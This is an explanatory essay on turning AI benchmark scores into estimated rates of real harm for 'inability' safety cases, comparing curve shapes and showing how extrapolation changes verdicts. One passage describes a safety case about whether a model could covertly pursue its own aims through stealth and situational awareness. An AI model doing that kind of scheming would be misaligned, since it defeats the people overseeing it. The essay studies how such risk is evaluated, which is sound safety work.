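# Choosing the curve that maps AI benchmark scores to rates of harmful success, and extrapolating it to a decision threshold

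## How a benchmark score becomes a claim that a model is not dangerous

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a power grid's computers or grow a virus, before deciding whether to release them. Because they can't cause the actual harm as a test, they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises that a computer can mark quickly and cheaply. When a model does badly on them, the developer may conclude that it lacks the capability to cause or enable the harm. This is called an inability argument because it relies only on the model's lack of capability, not on safeguards or the model's good behaviour.

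The difficult step is inferring the risk of real harm from a benchmark score. A model that solves 40% of a set of hacking puzzles won't necessarily succeed in 40% of real attacks. To estimate its real success rate, someone has to fit a curve that maps scores to rates of real success, usually through a handful of points, and then decide how far to trust that curve beyond the last point.

### The argument and its assumed step

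*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full inability argument for offensive hacking. It takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries have long used safety cases. In a companion note, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that collaborated on the template, says people already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

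The argument begins with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert attacks critical national infrastructure by finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI system "uplifts" this person if it raises their performance to that of a more skilled class of attacker, starting with a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers should examine at least the easiest such scenarios, on the reasoning that a system too weak to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

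Next the developer picks proxy tasks that stand in for the attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden string of characters in a target system. These are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or does not. One set of exercises covers discovering flaws and another covers exploiting them, and each has score thresholds that correspond to classes of attacker. The developer then runs the model on the exercises with good prompts and tools, so that a low score reflects the model's lack of ability rather than poor testing. The rest of the argument relies on the result, such as "no better than the apprentice baseline", as evidence.

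Goemans and colleagues connect that result to the power grid by substitution, which means replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. "The system is poor at finding flaws in real infrastructure" becomes "the system fails the flaw-finding exercises". This requires two assumptions, which the template states as separate claims. The exercises must be strong indicators of real ability, and the score threshold must sit where the system starts to be useful to a real attacker. Expert judgement and experiments on people of known skill can support both assumptions, but neither kind of evidence is very solid. Volunteers in a study do not have the motives or constraints of criminals, and a developer that wants to ship a product has a reason to choose tasks on which its model does badly. Goemans and colleagues kept their overall risk threshold qualitative for a related reason.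 They thought that tying test results to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that the field did not yet have.

Google DeepMind published a safety case of this type in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used results from proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked either the stealth or the situational awareness needed to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case for its explicitness but doubts that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. Its counter-example is the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any concealment. If this is right, even a perfectly accurate stealth score measures the wrong thing. The paper also argues that the test results should be judged by how strongly they support the inability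 claim, not simply by which tasks the model passed or failed. A curve is at least an attempt to estimate that strength, which a pass mark does not provide.

### From a pass mark to a curve

The proxy score, s, is a model's result on the cheap test. An anchor study is an expensive, realistic study that measures how often people or agents using a given model succeed at a harm-relevant task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one such study, a 2025 laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked with or without AI help. The outcome rate, p, is the share of attempts that succeed in an anchor study, or would succeed if somebody ran one. The decision threshold is the outcome rate at or above which the inability claim fails. It depends on how much risk a society will accept, so it can't be derived from statistics.

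In an invented example, three models with anchor studies score 20, 35 and 50 on a benchmark, and people using them succeed at the dangerous task 2%, 5% and 12% of the time. The observed range, the span of scores for which anchor studies exist, is 20 to 50. A regulator sets the decision threshold at a 20% success rate. An S-shaped curve through the three points reaches 20% at a score of about 60, which is the threshold score. A new model that scores 45 passes by about 15 points. One that scores 58 also passes, but by only about two points, and its score is above the observed range. The AI Security Institute advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold. One reason, in this example, is that there are no studies at scores just below the threshold score to check the curve against.

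The line has to bend because an outcome rate must stay between 0 and 1, and a straight line extended far enough does not. Statisticians therefore stretch the vertical scale near 0 and 1, so that the step from 1% to 2% takes up much more room than the step from 50% to 51%, and draw a straight line against the score on the stretched scale. The rule for stretching is called the link function. Undoing the stretch turns the straight line into a curve that stays between 0 and 1 and gives a predicted rate for any score. Three anchor studies give a fair idea of the line's position and slope, but they don't show which link function is right, so the modeller has to assume one.

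All of this assumes that the score predicts the outcome. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that proxy tasks do not always do so, especially when people and AI systems work together. It proposes requiring proof on similar tasks before extending a finding to dissimilar ones. As an example of sufficient proof, it gives a proxy that explains more than a quarter of the variation in results on new data, which could still leave nearly three quarters unexplained.

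### SaferAI's curves for cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI has built curves of this kind for cybercrime, using expert judgement in place of anchor studies. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used five exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve the five exercises. For each exercise, cybersecurity experts assumed it was the hardest task an AI model could solve, then estimated how likely a criminal gang using that model would be to succeed in making its malware. They started from a 25% chance for a gang without AI. Their estimates were 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark. Murray and colleagues then fitted a continuous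 curve to the estimates.

In December 2025 the group scaled this up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by a lone amateur to espionage by a state. Each scenario multiplies four kinds of factor: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. Experts estimate a factor at about five levels of difficulty on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of tasks built on real software flaws. At each level they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They discuss one another's answers and then estimate again. The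 modellers can join the resulting points and, according to the methodology paper, also extrapolate them into an explicit function.

Collecting these estimates takes considerable work. One scenario, in which a gang of about ten people holds a small or medium-sized firm to ransom, required 50 estimates from each of nine experts. Murray and colleagues used human experts only for this scenario. For the other eight, they simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same kind of question along with each of five invented professional profiles.

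In the pilot, the human experts agreed less as the tasks got harder. Their final estimates ran from 25.5% to 30% on the easiest task and from 27% to 45% on the next. Much of the spread on later tasks came from a split between two discussion groups, which had the same test results but disagreed about how steep the curve should be. One group thought that many gangs have limited skills, so a model able to solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought that real malware work is much messier than puzzles, so even a model that was excellent at puzzles would add little.

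The December results are more mixed. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, again spread out as tasks got harder, but estimates of probabilities did not. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability cannot exceed 1, which may keep the estimates close together regardless of what the experts know. An outcome rate is also a probability, so close agreement among experts about it may not mean they know it well. The panels were also small, and some answers were odd. One expert gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of difficulty, and another gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline.

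In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, these gaps compound, and the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one. The simulated estimates also varied less from one "expert" to the next. They sometimes fell as the tasks got harder, which makes little sense because, under the instructions, the imagined attacker's model could do all the easier tasks as well. Human experts grew more uncertain as the imagined capabilities rose beyond anything yet seen, but the simulated experts did not. Agreement among simulated experts is therefore weak evidence that a curve is right, especially at high scores.

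Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage and offer them mainly for comparisons, such as which attacks AI helps most. They acknowledge that no verifiable data link a benchmark score to a change in any of their risk factors, so the curves record what informed people believe about the relation. The choice of benchmark adds further doubt, because estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench and the group could not determine why. Commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, someone who referred to "our risk models" said that the reliance on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and that experts had sometimes found a task irrelevant to the step they had to estimate.

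### Inside and outside the observed range

Estimating a rate between two anchor studies is interpolation, and the studies on either side limit the error as long as higher scores go with higher rates. Estimating a rate beyond the lowest or highest studied score is extrapolation, and the result depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, continued from the nearest studies. The threshold score can lie outside the studied range even when the model under review lies inside it. This matters little for a verdict on that model, but a great deal to a developer who wants to set a score limit in advance for future models.

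A frontier model usually scores higher than any model with an anchor study. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new release, but realistic trials are slow and costly, and their results apply to the particular models tested, which newer ones soon overtake. Scores can also rise a long way in the time it takes to plan and report a trial. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024 and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. The anchor studies therefore cover weaker models, which rarely succeeded, and the inability claim depends on the curve staying low for some distance above their scores. If the true curve turns upward at a lower score than the assumed one, the developer clears a model that it should have stopped.

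In the opposite case, the anchor studies cover strong models and the model in question is weaker, such as a small, cheap version of a flagship. This case is sometimes easy to judge. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report on practice among leading developers, describes a "relative capability assessment", in which a new model scores consistently lower than one its developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the stronger model's outcome rate was below the decision threshold, the weaker model's should be too, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

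Comparing a new model with stronger ones doesn't show that it is under the threshold if the stronger ones were over it. Suppose that models scoring 70 and 80 led to success in 40% and 60% of attempts, that the decision threshold is 5%, and that the new model scores 35. Whether the new model is under the threshold then depends on how fast the success rate falls as the score falls. One common S-shaped curve through those two points puts the new model at about 4%, just under the threshold, but a curve that levels off slightly sooner as scores fall would put it over. A general benchmark can also fail to measure the ability that makes a model dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model able to handle new kinds of input useful for laboratory work could warrant thorough testing even if it scores below the frontier on general benchmarks.

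## The candidate curves and what each assumes

The candidate curves all start from the same straight line, z = a + b·s, where s is the proxy score, a is the intercept and b is the slope. They differ in F, the inverse of the link function, which converts z into an outcome rate, p = F(z).

Koenker and Yoon (2006), in *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, interpret F by giving each attempt a hidden margin, equal to z plus a random term for everything the score doesn't measure, such as the attacker's skill, the target's defences and luck. The attempt succeeds if the margin is above zero. The distribution of the random term determines F, so anyone who picks an S-shaped curve is also making a claim about how those unmeasured factors are distributed.

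| Curve | Outcome rate p, with z = a + b·s | Effect of one more point of score | At low scores | At high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z | adds b to the rate | falls below 0 | rises above 1 |
| Clipped linear | z, cut off at 0 and 1 | adds b, until the cut-off | exactly 0 | exactly 1 |
| Exponential (log link) | e^z | multiplies the rate by e^b | shrinks by a fixed factor per point | rises above 1 |
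| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | multiplies the odds by e^b | nearly the same as the exponential | gap to 1 shrinks by a fixed factor per point |
| Probit | Φ(z), the share of a bell curve below z | moves z by b standard deviations | shrinks by a growing factor per point | gap to 1 shrinks by a growing factor |
| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−e^z) | multiplies −log(1 − p) by e^b | nearly the same as the exponential | closes on 1 extremely fast |
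| Cauchy | 1/2 + arctan(z)/π | no fixed effect on rate or odds | shrinks very slowly | closes on 1 very slowly |
| General sigmoid | floor + (ceiling − floor)·F(z) | depends on F | levels off at the floor | levels off at the ceiling |

### Linear and exponential curves

In a linear model, an extra point of score adds the same amount to the outcome rate whether the rate is 2% or 52%. Battey, Cox and Jackson (2019), in *On the linear in probability model for binary data*, recommend it partly because its slope translates directly into a number of people. In their example, a survey of 9,043 young Americans, one more point on an aptitude test was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of attending a four-year college. The same line also predicted probabilities below 0 or above 1 for roughly 400 of those people, nearly all of them at the two ends of the test scale.

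The linear model does well in the middle of the range. Allison (2017), in *In Defense of Logit*, prefers the logistic curve but accepts Paul von Hippel's point that the two nearly coincide between rates of 20% and 80%. A straight line drawn through the logistic curve at those two rates stays within 1.7 percentage points of it in between. Below 20% the two diverge quickly, and the line reaches zero where the logistic curve still gives 9%. A line can also work at low rates if the range is narrow, for instance between two anchor studies at 3% and 5%. But von Hippel, who has built models of fraud and loan default, says the linear model often predicts poorly at the low rates typical of those risks. Dangerous-capability thresholds are likely to be at similarly low rates.

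Clipping replaces negative rates with 0 and rates above 1 with 1. It assumes that the random term in the hidden margin is spread evenly over a limited interval, so success is impossible below some score. One success below that score would disprove this, but no number of failures could prove it, because success might only be rare.

The exponential curve is a straight line in the logarithm of the rate, so the rate doubles each time the score rises by a fixed number of points. At high scores the curve can run past 1, and *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization* warns analysts to check for this when they fit such models. This is hardly a problem at low rates, where the exponential behaves much like the logistic. The logistic multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), which are almost equal to the rate when the rate is low (a 5% rate means odds of 5.3%). If a modeller fits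 both curves to two anchor studies with low rates, the exponential gives the higher rate at any score above theirs. Using it instead of the logistic therefore risks stopping a model that could have gone ahead.

### The logistic curve

The logistic formula gives odds of exactly e^z, which is why each extra point multiplies the odds by e^b. What the point adds to the rate depends on where the rate already is. Differentiating p with respect to s gives the slope:

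dp/ds = b·e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = b·p(1 − p)

The last step uses the fact that 1 − p = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). Differentiating again gives the curvature:

d²p/ds² = b²·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

The factor 1 − 2p is positive below a rate of 50% and negative above it, so the curve bends upward in its lower half and downward in its upper half. It is steepest at 50%, where the slope is b/4. A statistics blog discussion, *hierarchical logistic regression is easy in stan* (2015), gives the rule of thumb that dividing the coefficient by 4 yields the effect on the rate when the rate is near 50%.

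In the earlier invented example with three anchor studies, b is about 0.063, so each benchmark point multiplies the odds by about 1.065. One more point adds 0.12 percentage points to an outcome rate of 2%, 0.67 to a rate of 12% and 1.6 to a rate of 50%. A tolerable rate of serious harm is presumably well under 50%, so an inability argument usually concerns the part of the curve that bends upward. On that part, the outcome rate accelerates if benchmark scores rise steadily.

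The most principled of several reasons for preferring the logistic curve, repeated in the encyclopedia article *Logistic regression*, is that it maximises entropy and in that sense makes the fewest assumptions. This is true only among curves that reproduce certain averages in the data, including the average score of the successful attempts. If the modeller uses the logarithm of the score instead, the same argument yields a different curve.

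The other reasons are mostly practical, though some are historical. Gündüz and Fokoué (2015), in *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions*, say the logistic curve is popular because it is easy to interpret and compute. The Belgian mathematician Verhulst devised the function in the nineteenth century to describe population growth, and Cramer (2002), in *The Origins of Logistic Regression*, attributes its later spread through statistics to the careers and decisions of a few scholars. Gündüz and Fokoué also quote the probability theorist William Feller, who complained about the many attempts to prove a universal law of logistic growth. Feller pointed out that normal, Cauchy and other curves fitted the same data as well or better, and that population forecasts extrapolated from the logistic curve had proved unreliable.

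### The probit curve and bell-shaped difficulty

The probit curve comes from toxicology, where researchers used it to relate pesticide dose to the share of insects killed. Each insect has its own lethal dose. If those doses follow a bell curve, the share killed is the area under the curve to the left of the dose given. For AI, each attempt has a difficulty in place of a lethal dose, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the model's ability exceeds the average difficulty.

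The probit curve's low tail is much thinner than the logistic curve's. As z falls from −1 to −2, −3 and −4, the rate drops from 16% to 2.3%, 0.13% and 0.003%, so successive steps divide it by about 7, 17 and 43. Far down the logistic curve's tail, equal steps all divide the rate by about the same factor.

The usual argument for a bell shape is the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many small, independent influences is approximately normal. This is reasonable for the middle of the distribution, but the approximation is often worst in the tails, and claims about rare success depend on the tails. The approximation also fails if one large factor dominates. For example, whether an attacker has a password from an insider could matter more than everything else combined, and the difficulties would then form two clusters. Battey and colleagues favour hidden-variable models when the variable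 has a tangible meaning, as a lethal dose does, but the "difficulty" of a cyberattack is much less tangible.

The probit has one technical advantage when attackers differ from one another. Wang, Zhang and Tiwari (2025), in *The benefit of dose-exposure-response modeling in the estimation of dose-response relationship*, study drug trials, where the same dose produces different blood concentrations in different patients. They show that if each patient's response follows a probit curve and the concentrations are normally distributed, the average over patients is also a probit curve, but a shallower one. This isn't true of logistic curves. An anchor study reports an average over participants, so a modeller who assumes each participant follows a logistic curve shouldn't expect the study's outcome rates to follow one exactly.

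Many practitioners treat the logistic and probit curves as interchangeable, which is reasonable for sorting email into spam and non-spam at a 50% cut-off, but not for a decision threshold of 5% or 1%. Gündüz and Fokoué prove that the two curves always agree on whether success is more likely than failure. In their simulations, the probit slope was about 0.6 times the logistic slope, and after that rescaling the curves nearly coincide in the centre. However, their plots show the curves separating in the tails, where thresholds of 5% and 1% lie.

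### Independent chances and the complementary log-log curve

Suppose an attacker makes n independent tries, each with a small chance q of working. All of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−nq), so at least one works with probability close to 1 − e^(−nq). Here nq is the expected number of successes. If each extra point of score multiplies nq by e^b, then nq = e^z, where z is a linear function of the score with slope b. Substituting e^z for nq gives the complementary log-log curve, 1 − e^(−e^z).

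The complementary log-log curve leaves 0 gradually, as the logistic does, but approaches 1 much faster, and it is steepest at a rate of 63%. The standard example is an experiment that Bliss published in 1935, in which 481 flour beetles each received one of eight doses of carbon disulphide. Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, reanalyse it and find that the death rate approached 100% faster than a logistic curve predicts.

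The argument from independent chances has two weak points. First, repeated tries by the same person with the same AI model tend to fail for the same reason, for example because the person doesn't know a crucial step and the model can't supply it, so ten tries may be little more likely to succeed than one. Second, independence implies only the form 1 − e^(−nq), not that nq grows by a constant factor per point. If nq grew as a power of the score, the result would be a Weibull curve.

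The log-log curve, p = exp(−e^(−z)), is the mirror image of the complementary log-log curve. It suits an attempt that succeeds only if none of many independent obstacles stops it, and it drops towards 0 extremely fast as the score falls. In a standard textbook quoted by Koenker and Yoon, McCullagh and Nelder call its behaviour inappropriate for rates below one half and say that people seldom use it. Of the S-shaped curves here that never quite reach zero, it predicts the lowest rates for weak models far below the anchor studies, so a developer who chose it would need a good argument that attempts do face many independent obstacles.

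### The Cauchy curve

At the other extreme, the Cauchy curve assumes very large surprises are fairly common. Far below the centre, its rate is roughly 1/(π·|z|), so halving the rate requires doubling the distance. It gives 3.2% at z = −10 and 1.6% at z = −20, whereas the logistic curve gives about 0.005% at z = −10.

Koenker and Yoon recommend the Cauchy curve for data with a few outcomes that would be almost impossible under the other curves, such as a success where failure looked certain. One such outcome can shift a probit or logistic fit a lot, but it shifts a Cauchy fit less. Koenker and Yoon note that recording errors can produce these outcomes. If recording errors produced them here, the heavy tail reflects the quality of the records, not the danger of weak models. Occasional successes by luck, or by a route that doesn't involve the AI, would be real, but a fixed floor would describe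 them better than a rate that keeps falling slowly.

### Logistic curves and sigmoids

"Sigmoid" means any S-shaped curve, including the logistic, probit, complementary log-log and Cauchy curves. The logistic curve is the sigmoid that runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1, is symmetrical about 50% and multiplies the odds by a constant for each unit increase in its input. Machine-learning papers often use "sigmoid" and "logistic" as synonyms. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses the phrase "the standard logistic (sigmoid) function" when describing how benchmark scores rise with training compute. Evidence that a quantity rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off supports a sigmoid, but not the logistic in particular.

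The general form is p = floor + (ceiling − floor)·F(a + b·s). Maia Polo and colleagues build on earlier work that sets the ceiling to 1 and uses the floor to allow for correct guesses. In drug research, Wang and colleagues describe a logistic curve in the logarithm of the concentration, scaled to run between a floor and a ceiling.

With a logistic F, the slope of the general curve is

dp/ds = b·(p − floor)(ceiling − p)/(ceiling − floor)

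The turning point is now halfway between floor and ceiling. If real attacks could never succeed more than 30% of the time and the floor were zero, the curve would start to flatten at 15%. Each extra point now multiplies (p − floor)/(ceiling − p) by a constant, instead of the odds of success, and calculating that ratio requires knowing both limits. The curve has four unknowns even after the modeller has settled on F, and Wang and colleagues say that the steepness is often hard to estimate. They decline to add a fifth parameter because a dose-finding trial rarely has more than four doses. There are likely to be just as few anchor studies of AI models.

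### The horizontal scale

None of these formulas specifies the scale of the score. The score could be the raw benchmark percentage, the log-odds of that percentage, or the logarithm of the length of task that the model can complete, and this choice affects the curve as much as the choice of F does.

On the raw scale, going from 50% to 55% counts for as much as going from 90% to 95%. On the log-odds scale, the second step is 3.7 times as large. A logistic curve in the log-odds of the score amounts to a power law between two sets of odds, with s written as a fraction:

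p/(1 − p) = e^a·(s/(1 − s))^b

With a positive b, this forces the outcome rate to 0 at a score of zero and to 1 at a perfect score, so it assumes that a model with a perfect score always succeeds in the real task. The logistic curve in the raw score doesn't fix the rate at either end. In the invented example, it gives a model with a perfect score an outcome rate of about 76%.

When a curve uses the logarithm of task length, ratios matter instead of differences. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty, and under a logistic curve each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 2^b. Toxicologists also use logarithms for doses, and CRAN's *Package 'glmx'*, the manual for a statistics package, lists the flour-beetle doses in base 10.

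Any rising S-shaped curve is exactly logistic on some scale. For example, replacing the score s with the log-odds of Φ(a + b·s) turns the probit curve p = Φ(a + b·s) into a logistic curve with the same predictions. A claim that the relation "is logistic" is therefore meaningless without a named scale. Two modellers who both use logistic regression have chosen different curves if one uses raw scores and the other uses their log-odds.

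### Letting the data choose the shape

Instead of committing to one link, a modeller can fit a family of curves with an extra parameter for shape. The statistician Aranda-Ordaz proposed two such families in 1981. Ebrahim and colleagues use the asymmetric one:

p = 1 − (1 + α·e^z)^(−1/α)

At α = 1 this is the logistic curve, and as α shrinks towards 0 it becomes the complementary log-log. The same formula results if successes come from independent chances and each attacker's expected number of successes is e^z times a personal factor, averaged over attackers, where the factor follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance α. In this model, the complementary log-log curve assumes that attackers are identical, and the logistic assumes that their personal factors have a variance of 1. This is a better mechanical reason for using the logistic than most, although nobody has measured α for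 people who misuse AI.

The other family is symmetrical. According to *Variable dispersion beta regressions with parametric link functions* (2017), it approaches the logistic curve as its parameter λ approaches 0, is close to the probit at λ = 0.39, and is a straight line at λ = 1.

Stukel's family, from 1988, has one shape parameter for each half of the curve. It replaces z in the logistic formula with a bent version, G. Below 50%, where z is negative:

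G = (1 − e^(−α₂·z))/α₂ if α₂ is positive, and G = log(1 + α₂·z)/α₂ if α₂ is negative

A positive α₂ makes the low tail thinner than the logistic tail, a negative one makes it heavier, and zero leaves z unchanged. A second parameter, α₁, has the same effect on the tail above 50%. Das (2016), in *Benchmark Dose Estimation using a Family of Link Functions*, reports that setting both parameters to about 0.165 approximates the probit, while α₁ = 0.62 and α₂ = −0.037 approximate the complementary log-log. Das uses the family to estimate the dose at which the extra risk reaches a level such as 1% or 10%, which is the toxicologist's equivalent of a threshold score. Estimating the shape along with the line makes the slope estimate less certain.

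A link test uses such a family to check an already fitted curve. *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning* (2016) sets out the procedure. The analyst fits the logistic model, computes one or more extra variables from the fitted values, and refits the model with them included. Stukel's test adds two variables, half the square of z where the fitted probability is above 50% and minus half the square where it is below. If the link is right, their coefficients should be close to zero. Pregibon's 1980 test works the same way, using a family with one parameter for tail weight and another for lopsidedness.

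Koenker and Yoon suggest having at least 500 observations before using these methods to tell probit-like from Cauchy-like tails. In their simulations, Pregibon's test detected a moderate departure in tail weight only 17% of the time with 500 observations and 35% of the time with 1,000. It detected a large departure in both tail weight and lopsidedness 89% of the time with 500. They estimated tail weight less precisely than lopsidedness, partly because a change in the slope can offset a change in the tails. This is a problem for inability arguments, which often depend on the tail.

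A wrong curve is even harder to detect when success is rare. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 1,000 records with success in about 10% of them, and applied a version of Stukel's test that limits the influence of extreme records. When the true curve was complementary log-log, the test rejected the logistic 6% of the time, barely above the 5% expected if the logistic were correct. It rejected the logistic 10% of the time when the true curve was probit, and 33% when it was log-log. Data errors can also make a correct curve look wrong. In a setting where success was more common, a single gross error in one explanatory variable, among 1,000 records, raised the false-alarm rate of the ordinary Stukel test from 5% to 37%. A benchmark score entered on the wrong scale could be such an error.

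Even the flour beetle data, with eight doses and nearly 500 animals, don't establish which curve is right. The Akaike information criterion, a common measure of fit in which lower is better, clearly favors the complementary log-log curve (368.7) over the logistic (376.5). But the routine Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected with observed deaths group by group, did not reject the logistic when Ebrahim and colleagues ran it with one group per dose (p = 0.124). When they let the groups cut across doses, the p-value ranged from 0.006 to 0.78, depending only on the random order in which beetles with the same dose appeared in the file.

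Anchor studies provide weaker evidence about the curve's shape than the beetle data because the number of different scores matters as well as the number of attempts. A trial with 500 participants who all use the same AI model contributes only one point to the curve, however precisely it measures the success rate. With three such trials at different scores, a two-parameter curve leaves one spare point to check the fit. An Aranda-Ordaz curve has three parameters and leaves none, while Stukel's family has four, more than three points can determine.

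## Why curves that fit the same studies disagree at the threshold

Suppose two models have anchor studies. People using the weaker model, which scores 0.30 on a benchmark marked from 0 to 1, succeed at a harmful task in 5% of attempts. People using the stronger model, which scores 0.50, succeed in 15%. The decision threshold is a 40% success rate, and a developer needs to know whether a new model that scores 0.80 falls below it.

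Any of the curves with two unknowns, a and b, can pass exactly through both points, so the studies don't rule any of them out. For the logistic curve, the log-odds of 5% and 15% are −2.944 and −1.735. They rise by 1.210 over 0.20 of score, so the slope b is 6.05. Another 0.30 of score adds 1.815, which brings the log-odds to 0.08 and the outcome rate to 52%. The 40% threshold has log-odds of −0.405, which the line reaches at a score of 0.72.

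On the exponential curve, the rate triples between the two studies, so it triples again with every further 0.20 of score and reaches 15% × 3^1.5, or 78%, at 0.80. A sigmoid with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 30% reaches 28% at the same score. The two studies' rates are one sixth and one half of that ceiling, so we fit a logistic curve to those fractions and multiply its value at 0.80 by 30%.

| Curve through both studies | Rate at 0.40 | Rate at 0.80 | Threshold score for 40% |
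|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid with a 30% ceiling | 9.3% | 27.5% | never |
| Linear | 10.0% | 30.0% | 1.00 |
| Probit | 9.0% | 45.1% | 0.76 |
| Logistic | 8.8% | 52.0% | 0.72 |
| Complementary log-log | 8.7% | 60.0% | 0.70 |
| Exponential | 8.7% | 77.9% | 0.68 |

At a benchmark score of 0.40, between the two studies' scores, the six curves' predictions are within 1.4 percentage points of each other. At 0.80 they span 50 points. The new model would be cleared under the linear curve and the sigmoid with a ceiling, but stopped under the other four. The Cauchy curve also passes through both studies, but it is more extreme than any of the six, predicting 7.5% at 0.40 and 93% at 0.80.

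The log-log curve, which runs from 0 to 1 like the logistic, gives 38%, so a curve can clear the model without having a ceiling below 1 or being a straight line. Changing the scale of the score can also change the verdict, even if the curve stays logistic. At a score of 0.80, a logistic curve in the logarithm of the score gives 35% and clears the model, but one in the log-odds of the score gives 56% and does not.

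The verdict can also change within a single family of curves as its shape parameter varies continuously. The asymmetric Aranda-Ordaz family has a curve that fits both studies exactly for every value of its parameter, α. The predicted rate at a score of 0.80 is close to 60% when α is near 0, and falls to 52% at α = 1, 44% at α = 3 and 39% at α = 5. Under the independent-chances interpretation, α measures how much attackers differ from one another, so whether this model passes depends on a variance that neither study measured.

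The curves would disagree much less if the decision threshold were close to the observed rates. If the threshold were 20%, all six curves in the table would reach it at a score between 0.55 and 0.60. The choice of curve would then matter only for models that scored in that range.

### Why the gap grows so fast

A Taylor expansion, which rebuilds a curve from its level, slope and higher derivatives at one point, explains the pattern. Let f and g be two curves with the same level and the same slope at a score s₀. At a distance d from s₀ the level and slope terms cancel, which leaves

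f(s₀ + d) − g(s₀ + d) = ½·[f″(s₀) − g″(s₀)]·d² + ⅙·[f‴(s₀) − g‴(s₀)]·d³ + …

The leading term in the gap between the curves depends on their difference in curvature and grows with the square of the distance from the studies, so it is 16 times as large at four times the distance. Farther out, the cubic and higher-order terms also begin to matter.

At a score of 0.40, the example's logistic curve has a rate of 8.8%, a slope of 0.485 and a second derivative of 2.42. The tangent at that point omits the squared and higher terms of the curve's Taylor series. At a distance of 0.10, the squared term is 1.2 percentage points and the cubic term is 0.15. At the new model's score of 0.80, a distance of 0.40, they are 19 and 10 points. The tangent predicts a rate of 28% there. Adding the squared and cubic terms raises this to 57%, and the remaining terms lower it to the curve's actual value of 52%.

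The two studies fix two points on the curve, not a level and a slope at one point, but the argument hardly changes. If h is the difference between two curves that agree at 0.30 and 0.50, then at any other score

h(s) = ½·h″·(s − 0.30)·(s − 0.50)

where h″ is the difference in curvature at some score within the range that covers s and the two studies. The product of the brackets is −0.01 at a score of 0.40 and 0.15 at 0.80, which is 15 times as large. The actual gap between the linear and logistic curves grows a little faster, from 1.2 points to 22, because the logistic curve bends more sharply just above the studies than between them. The gap is 4 points at 0.60 and 12 at 0.70.

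The product also changes sign at each study, so a curve that bends upward runs below the straight line joining the studies when it is between them and above that line when it is outside them. If the true curve is logistic, the linear fit slightly overstates the rate at a score of 0.40 (10.0% against 8.8%), but understates it at 0.80 (30% against 52%) and at 0.20 (zero against 2.8%). A reviewer who tested the linear fit with a third study at 0.40 would therefore find a small error in the safe direction, and would be wrong to expect the same at 0.80.

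Linear fits are optimistic in this way only where the true curve bends upward. A tangent to the lower half of a logistic curve lies below the curve until the two cross somewhere above 50%. For a tangent drawn at a rate of 40%, they cross at about 70%. In the example, the line through the studies rises so slowly that the logistic curve would cross it only at a score above 2, so if the true curve is logistic, the linear fit understates the rate at every possible score above 0.50. The sigmoid with a 30% ceiling starts to flatten at 15%, the rate in the stronger study, so the line overstates that curve's rate at a score of 0.80.

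### Why textbooks treat the choice as unimportant

*Four Reasons To Use Logit* (Zorn, 2016) reports that nearly all textbooks present the choice between the logistic and probit curves as low-stakes. That is fair advice for describing the data in hand. In their college survey, Battey and colleagues found that even the linear and logistic models had remarkably similar ratios between their coefficients, so the estimated importance of a test score relative to family income was about the same in both.

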